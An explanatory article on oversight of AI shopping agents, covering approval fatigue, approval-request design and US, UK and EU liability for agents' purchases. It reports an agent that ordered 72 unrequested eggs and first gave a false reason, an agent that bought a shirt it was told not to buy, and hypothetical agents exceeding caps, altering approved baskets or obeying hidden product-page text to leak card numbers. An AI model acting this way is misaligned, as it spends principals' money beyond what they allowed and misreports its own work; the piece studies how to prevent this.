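At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them, which leaves 646 soft blocks. One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but without the price feed its message was only that the total "cannot be found", and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader could override all the soft blocks with one click or cancel the whole basket, and chose to override them without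 scrolling down.

The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, or almost 3,400 times the intended amount.

The trading software rejected another $7 billion of orders and began selling the rest in small pieces, while its automatic controls suspended $163 billion of orders. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the team covering didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. At 9:07 the trader noticed a strange position in another system, and by 9:10 had canceled the basket. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

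The basket totaled $444 billion, and a hard block on total value would have canceled every order. The existing hard block on value applied to each order separately and allowed up to $2 billion. The orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed, just as many small purchases can pass a per-purchase cap. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The missing price feed might not have disabled such a block, since the soft block on the total triggered without the feed. The London desk adopted the same limit as New York 11 days after the error.

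The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. In its summary of the case, the FCA blamed poor design for letting the trader dismiss the warnings unread. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, adds that traders may have learned to do this because they could clear a long list with one click.

### Seventy-two eggs

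In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith missed a much smaller mistake. He gave an AI agent a photo of his shopping list, and the agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in his basket. Smith checked out the basket himself and received 72 eggs, as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*.

When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When he replied that the list had no such line, the agent conceded that it had added them for no reason. The story comes from a screenshot Smith posted, so it isn't clear how prominently the store displayed the eggs at checkout. But the incident shows that an approval threshold of zero doesn't stop a mistake if the approver doesn't compare the basket with the list.

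### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

No public study appears to have measured how often shoppers approve a wrong basket when spending their own money. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 US adults who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and two of those were purchases: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

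One group decided on every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and sent the others, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For spending money, 31 of its 35 members chose "ask", so they still had to decide on the purchases.

| Group | Approved the insurance | Approved the lounge pass |
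|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 12 of 34 (35%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Model screened actions first | 22 of 44 (50%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| Set their own rules first | 19 of 31 (61%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Overall, people refused these purchases a little more than half the time, well below the 80% catch rate in the earlier break-even example. Some may have approved the insurance because they thought it was a good idea, and nobody was spending real money. The experiment can't show why people who had set their own rules approved more, but they may have assumed the rules were already protecting them. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

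Larger studies exist for coding agents, which ask permission to run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers, and each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

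The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone spending their own money. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People can also be confident in work they haven't checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed the automatic tests, participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A "verified" badge on a purchase request could have the same effect as a passed test if the approver takes it to mean that the order is right.

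*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on mock websites with manipulative designs. When people worked alone, 70% noticed and removed an extra item the site had added to their cart, but only 20% found important information hidden on a page. When they supervised a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent, a third avoided the hidden-information trap. Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." An approver is therefore more likely to catch an unwanted item than a poor choice of product, because the cart doesn't show the alternatives.

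### What a request should show

A request should start with the total price, including tax and delivery. The Citigroup trader approved a correct total of $196 billion, so the request should also give an amount to compare it with, such as the budget or the usual cost of similar orders. The seller that will collect the money should appear next to the total, along with whether the principal has bought from it before.

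The items need quantities that a person can picture. "72 eggs" is harder to overlook than "Large eggs, 18 ct × 4". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar problem in 31 of 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, in which the approval request displayed a command instead of its effect. A request that reads only "Complete checkout?" also fails to show the effect.

An approval request should list additions, replacements and anything the agent couldn't find before the items that match the instruction. The requests in Yan's experiment described each action in neutral terms. A label such as "You didn't ask for this" might have led more people to refuse the insurance, but the experiment didn't test one.

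Ordinary code can find the differences if it has a written list to compare with the basket. When the list is a photo, a model has to transcribe it first and may make mistakes. The principal should therefore confirm the typed version before the agent starts shopping. Smith's confirmed list would have contained no eggs, so the code could have flagged all four cartons.

Recurring charges need their own line with the amount, the first payment date and the way to cancel, because the total due today may not include them. The approver also needs the refund terms to judge how much a mistake would cost. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted similar information about an agent's actions: whether an action matched their intention, whether they could undo it and whether they could later work out what had happened.

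The program should take all these facts from the store's final checkout and the payment request, never from the agent's summary. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. An agent that wrongly treats eggs as part of the list may describe the basket as "everything on your list". An approver relying on that summary would not see the error, just as the Citigroup trader saw no error when comparing 58 million with 58 million. A manipulated agent could also deliberately hide an item, which AP2's trusted screen is designed to prevent.

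Store data can mislead too, because the store writes the item names and could call an unwanted warranty a "care package". The total and the recipient are harder to disguise if the program reads them from the payment request. The agent can still explain its choices, but the explanation should appear below the facts and be labeled as the agent's own.

### Two requests for the same $180 of groceries

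Here are a poor approval request and a good one for the same order. The agent has added eggs and replaced the fish, and the store has added a trial membership.

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Your groceries are ready! Total: $180 | Pay $180 to Hill Street Market |
| Usual cost | Not shown | $130 to $150 |
| Not on the list | Not shown | 72 eggs (4 cartons), $36 |
| Replacements | Not shown | Salmon instead of cod, $14 |
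| Other items | "Everything on your list" | 24 items from your list, $121 (tap to view) |
| Delivery | Not shown | $9 |
| Recurring charges | Not shown | Membership: free for 30 days, then $12 a month |
| Refunds | Not shown | None for fresh food after delivery |
| Choices | Approve or cancel | Approve, change the basket or cancel |
| Approval expires | Not shown | 6:15 p.m. |

With the poor request, the principal can judge only whether $180 is a plausible price for groceries, and it is. The good request shows that the order costs at least $30 more than usual and that the eggs account for the difference. Without the eggs, the total would be $144.

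The option to change the basket matters because a person who can only approve or cancel may accept a small mistake to avoid losing the whole order. The store could also leave the eggs and the membership unselected until the principal adds them, so that an inattentive principal would get neither. This default works less well for replacements, since leaving out the salmon could mean having nothing for dinner.

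The good request is longer, but it still fits on a phone screen because the 24 expected items are collapsed. If the program listed them all first, the eggs might be below the visible part of the screen, as most of Citigroup's warnings were.

### Tying the approval to one basket

Even a careful review is useless if the agent can change the order afterward. A program can prevent this in five steps:

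1. It saves the store's final checkout, including the seller, items, quantities, total, currency, delivery address and any recurring charges.
2. It computes a hash of this record and shows the record to the principal.
3. If the principal approves, it stores the approval with the hash and an expiry time.
4. Just before paying, it computes the hash of the current checkout. If the hash has changed or the approval has expired, it asks again.
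5. It marks the approval as used, so the agent can't pay twice with it.

Without the fourth step, an agent could get approval for the groceries and then add a $40 bottle of wine, or send the order to a different address. The approval still needs an expiry time even if the basket stays the same, because the principal's needs can change. Someone who approved a grocery order on Monday may have gone to the store by Wednesday.

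An exact match is inconvenient for groceries, because stores price some food by weight and may run out of an item after the customer has paid. As with the train ticket, the principal can approve a slightly higher total in advance, such as $185. The request must show that limit, and the program still requires the same items, seller and address.

### Fewer requests or more

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval too often can make an agent less safe. It compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second reviewer gets tired and starts approving without looking, so more harmful actions can get through. This result comes from a mathematical model, not a study of reviewers, but it is consistent with the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. People may also stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 incident reports about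 agents and files, users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of requests per session.

The case for more requests is that early checks keep small mistakes from growing. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants checked the work either at several points or only at the end. With checks along the way, they finished the shopping tasks 17% faster, and each check took less time because it covered fewer steps. Across all three kinds of task, 81% of participants preferred checking along the way.

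The extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would probably save less time with a more reliable agent. The experiment measured speed and preference, not whether people caught more mistakes.

The subject of approval requests may matter more than their number. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent proposed, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, but a shopping agent needs to find that out. For the groceries, it could ask the principal to confirm the list at the start and the basket at the end, instead of asking about each of the 26 products.

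A household whose agent makes 20 purchases a month can probably review all of them without the fatigue Anthropic measured, which built up over dozens of approval requests in one session. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 actions refused more of the unrequested ones than people who received about 11 approval requests. The groups also differed in other ways, but the result gives little reason to expect that slightly fewer requests will make people more careful.

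When an employee approves 200 purchases a day, the company should let software handle whatever it can check reliably, such as the supplier, price and quantity on a purchase order. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those. A person can add more to a purchase decision when they have information the software lacks, such as whether the team still needs the item.

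People can supervise an agent without approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. A principal who reduces the number of approval requests should therefore have a live list of purchases and a way to stop the agent.

A company can measure whether its approvers are paying attention by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. For example, it could add 20 fake orders a month, each with an obvious mistake, and make sure its software never pays them. An approver who stops eight of the 20 has a catch rate of 40%. Someone who misses many may need a break, a different task or more training.

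The company should plant these errors regularly, because the extra caution after a mistake may not last. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The company should also tell approvers what they missed. Participants caught 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

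## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

When a limit fails to stop a purchase, who bears the loss in the US depends first on whether the payment was "unauthorized". Consumer law defines that term more narrowly than most principals would expect.

### What counts as an unauthorized payment

So far, authorization has meant the issuer's approval of a payment. In consumer law, it depends on whether the account holder gave permission, so a thief's payment is unauthorized even if the issuer approved it. Regulation E defines the term for debit cards, prepaid accounts and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation Z defines it for credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both federal regulations with official commentary.

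Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* does not count a payment as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it. For example, if a co-worker borrows a debit card to buy lunch and also buys a $300 jacket, the consumer is fully liable for the jacket. The consumer remains liable for the co-worker's purchases until they tell the bank that the co-worker may no longer use the card.

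The rule for credit cards is similar. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* adds that a person can have implied or apparent authority, meaning permission that others can reasonably infer from the circumstances. State law determines whether that authority exists.

A consumer can owe hundreds of dollars more if the spender had permission to use the card. If a thief spends $600 with a stolen debit card, the consumer owes at most $50 after reporting it within two business days and at most $500 after a later report, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). A consumer who misses a 60-day deadline can also owe the full amount of later thefts. With a credit card, the consumer owes at most $50, or nothing if the thief ordered online using only the card details. If someone with permission to use the card spends $600 on the wrong things, the consumer owes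 all of it.

### Does access to a card authorize everything an agent buys?

Neither regulation mentions AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm analysis, considers the question largely settled between customers and banks. In its view, someone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows until they notify the bank. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, found no CFPB guidance on the question as of November 2026.

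Part of the uncertainty is about who initiates the payment. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, in which case the consumer made the payment and bears the loss. It could instead treat the agent's provider as the person who paid, but the consumer would still bear the loss because they gave that company the card.

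A consumer has a better argument that a payment was unauthorized if the agent used a card it was never given, such as an everyday card saved in a store account. The bank can reply that the consumer gave the agent access to that account. That reply is stronger for a credit card, because an order from the consumer's own account may create apparent authority. Keeping the goods also weakens the consumer's case, because a payment that benefited the consumer doesn't count as unauthorized.

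Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, as Chargeflow summarizes them, a payment is authorized if the payer agreed to it in the way they had arranged with their payment provider. The provider usually bears the loss from an unauthorized payment unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A principal who consented to spending up to £120 may therefore have a better argument against a £190 payment than a US consumer would. The Treasury asked whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for agents, but had not published its response by November 16, 2026.

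### What card networks and regulators have said

Visa has taken the clearest position. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes Visa's rules of October 24, 2026, which make the cardholder responsible for any actions of an agent payment provider "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require the provider to verify the cardholder's identity, buy only according to the cardholder's criteria and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider that breaks the rules. If an agent ignores a cap, Visa could therefore disqualify its provider while the cardholder still pays for the purchase.

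Visa's clause can't remove a consumer's rights under federal law. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that neither network rules nor a contract can reduce the protections of Regulation E. If a criminal steals the card details from the agent's provider, any payments the criminal makes are still unauthorized. The clause matters more when the agent had permission to use the card and made a mistake.

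In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The protection covers agents registered with American Express, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, so a customer can't assume it applies to every agent that can use the card.

US regulators have said little about this. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. Backbase's *AI in banking* notes that when bank regulators updated their guidance on model risk in April, they did not cover agentic AI.

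The European Commission went further on November 11 by proposing the Digital Fairness Act. Under Article 26, consumers could choose to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. The second option would amount to a legal right to an approval threshold. If a merchant pays the agent's provider for a recommendation, the consumer would have to confirm the purchase whatever setting they chose. Consumers would keep their existing rights even if the agent bought without asking, although national law would still decide whether the contract was valid.

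### Four purchases under the rules

| What happens | Is the payment unauthorized? | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $320 despite a $250 cap | Probably not | The principal, unless the issuer is responsible for the cap |
| The agent buys the wrong $110 headphones | No | The principal |
| A dishonest seller manipulates the agent into paying $90 | Probably not, unless the seller stole the card details | The principal, unless the card details were stolen or the goods don't arrive as agreed |
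| The principal approves 72 eggs by mistake | No | The principal |

Liability for the $320 payment depends largely on who was supposed to enforce the cap. If the cap was only in the agent's instructions, the agent is like the co-worker who bought the jacket. If the issuer had promised to decline anything above $250, the principal can argue that the issuer broke its promise, and also that by setting the cap they notified the issuer that larger payments weren't authorized. The second argument is uncertain because the commentary describes withdrawing a person's permission altogether, not limiting it to a certain amount.

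The customer has a weaker claim over the wrong headphones, because the agent had permission to buy headphones and stayed within the cap. Regulation Z gives credit card customers a remedy for goods not delivered as agreed, and the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* includes the wrong goods and the wrong quantity among its examples. The customer would have a valid dispute if the agent had ordered the right pair and the store had sent another, but the store delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

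If a dishonest seller hides text on a product page that makes the agent reveal the card number, and later uses the number for other charges, those charges are probably unauthorized. According to the CFPB, a consumer who is tricked into sharing account details hasn't "furnished" them in the legal sense. The same should arguably hold when someone tricks the consumer's agent.

If the text instead persuades the agent to buy a $90 warranty, the agent itself pays with a card it was allowed to use. Regulation Z's commentary also covers transactions that a person "otherwise initiated" through fraud, so a credit card customer could argue that the seller initiated the payment by manipulating the agent. Regulation E's commentary covers only access obtained through fraud or robbery, so a debit card customer would have a harder time making that argument.

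If the seller sends nothing, a credit card customer can dispute the charge without proving that anyone manipulated the agent. The CFPB's list of errors under Regulation E doesn't include undelivered goods, so a debit card customer relies mainly on the card network's dispute rules. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that new payment systems, such as those based on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency), may not offer similar protection. An agent looking for the lowest fee could choose one of these systems and give up the principal's right to dispute the charge.

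The egg purchase is the clearest case because the principal made it personally. Under Regulation E, a bank can't use a consumer's carelessness as a reason to make them pay more for a thief's transfers, but this rule doesn't make a payment the consumer approved unauthorized. The result could be different if the principal approved one basket and the agent paid for another. A saved copy of the approved basket would then help the principal.

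### Refunds, card disputes and claims against the provider

Suppose an agent orders $140 running shoes in size 9 after the principal asked for size 10.5. The simplest remedy is a refund under the store's return policy, which may apply no matter who chose the wrong size, as long as the shoes are unworn and the principal returns them in time. The principal may have to pay for return shipping, and if the agent chose a final-sale pair to save $10, the principal may not be able to get a refund.

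A customer can dispute a card charge with the issuer without contacting the store first. Under Regulation Z, the customer has 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge to report a billing error in writing, and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The issuer must finish investigating within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. However, if an agent orders the wrong size, that isn't a delivery error by the store.

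Goodwin expects some customers who regret a purchase to report a delivery problem instead. If the issuer credits the customer, the merchant usually bears the loss through a chargeback, in which the card network takes the money back from the merchant's side. Merchants with too many chargebacks can be penalized or lose the ability to accept cards.

Regulation Z also lets a customer raise most claims against a merchant with the card issuer. The customer must first try to settle with the merchant, and the claim can't exceed the unpaid balance for the purchase. In most cases the purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place.

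Only a claim against the agent's provider directly addresses the agent's misunderstanding. According to Goodwin, the result would depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's stated criteria but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was an implied condition, and the provider could reply that the user never mentioned it. For $140 shoes, the time and cost of a legal claim would probably exceed the loss, so a provider's voluntary refund policy may be more useful than the right to sue.

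Companies have fewer protections than consumers. Regulation E covers only accounts for personal or household use. For a company's bank transfers, state law generally makes a payment binding if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody at the company authorized the payment. Regulation Z's $50 limit on liability for unauthorized credit card use also protects businesses, but an issuer that provides at least ten employee cards can agree on different terms with the company.

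### What a signed mandate proves

A signed mandate can settle part of a dispute over what the principal allowed. Under AP2, whoever examines the dispute recomputes the hash of the store's checkout and verifies that the mandates and receipts refer to the same purchase. If they match, the records show what limits the principal approved, what the store offered and what the agent accepted. If the mandate had a $120 limit, for example, the records would show that a $140 payment should have failed.

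The same records could hurt a principal whose agent bought the wrong item. If the agent left "noise-canceling" out of the mandate the principal signed, the store could prove that ordinary headphones matched the mandate. The principal would need the original conversation to show that the agent made a mistake, and the agent's provider may be the only company that has it.

*An AI agent spent your money* (Stuff, August 2026) shows how accurate records can fail to settle a dispute. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The store has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the user's instruction, and the payment company has the charge. The store may not have received the instruction not to buy, and may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier.

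The article proposes that the provider keep the original request, turn it into limits the user approves, and attach a task reference that every company saves with its own records. The store would check the purchase against those limits before completing the sale. AP2 provides some of this evidence, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how anyone can retrieve them.

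Retrieval of the checkout mandate matters because AP2 lists only the agent and the store as possible sources for it, and these are the two parties a principal is most likely to blame. The issuer may have the payment mandate, but that doesn't list the items.

A customer who has the full record may still have trouble using it in a dispute. TinyFish found that Visa's and Mastercard's public dispute guides have no category for an agent's mistake and no field for the contents of a mandate. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but it wouldn't expressly require companies to link those records across a purchase.

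### Who has a reason to keep the limit tight

Unlike a broker, whose own money is at risk, an agent's provider may have little reason to keep limits tight. If a provider's agents make a million $100 purchases a month, 2% are wrong, and half the price of each wrong purchase is unrecoverable, the mistakes cost $1 million a month, or $1 per purchase. A check that costs 10 cents per purchase and prevents half of these losses would save 50 cents per purchase. This is clearly worthwhile for a provider that pays for mistakes, but if principals pay for them, the provider spends $100,000 a month to save other people's money, and its main reward is a better reputation.

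There is still a good case for leaving the loss with the principal, who knows what they wanted and how much they can afford to lose. Someone who expected a refund for every mistake might set the cap at $5,000 or approve baskets without reading them. This works best when the principal can choose a low cap and trust it to hold, but it works badly when the cap fails because of software they can't inspect.

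Merchants are well placed to prevent losses from misleading product pages because they write the descriptions. They can also often resell returned goods. A store that had to pay for losses caused by confusing offers would have a reason to make them clearer and to ask for confirmation before a final sale. But it can't correct the buyer's instructions to the agent if it never receives them. Stores that regularly paid for agents' misunderstandings might block agents. Goodwin notes that small merchants have less power than large ones to pass the loss to the agent's provider by contract.

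If issuers bore the loss, they would have the same reason as brokers to enforce limits strictly, and they could spread the losses over many customers. The Consumer Bankers Association credits federal limits on consumers' liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments, and the same might happen with agents. However, issuers that can't check the items might set very low caps or refuse agents' payments altogether. American Express limits this risk by covering only registered agents.

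The provider is the only party that can make the agent better at understanding requests. If it bore the loss, it would have good reason to start new users with low caps and raise them as the agent's record improved. A small provider might not be able to pay after a serious fault, so it would need insurance or enough capital. A provider might also ask the principal to approve every purchase just to avoid bearing the loss. Approval should therefore shift the loss to the principal only if the approval request accurately showed the basket and the total.

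A fairer arrangement would assign each loss to whoever was responsible for the check that failed. The issuer would pay if it approved a payment above a cap it had promised to enforce, the store if it accepted a basket outside the mandate, the provider if its agent misread an instruction, and the principal if they had seen and approved a basket containing a mistake. This would require records that most purchases still lack. Chargeflow cites the security firm Arkose Labs, which found that only 2.3% of legitimate AI agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 had a verified signature identifying the agent, let alone one showing what its principal had asked for.
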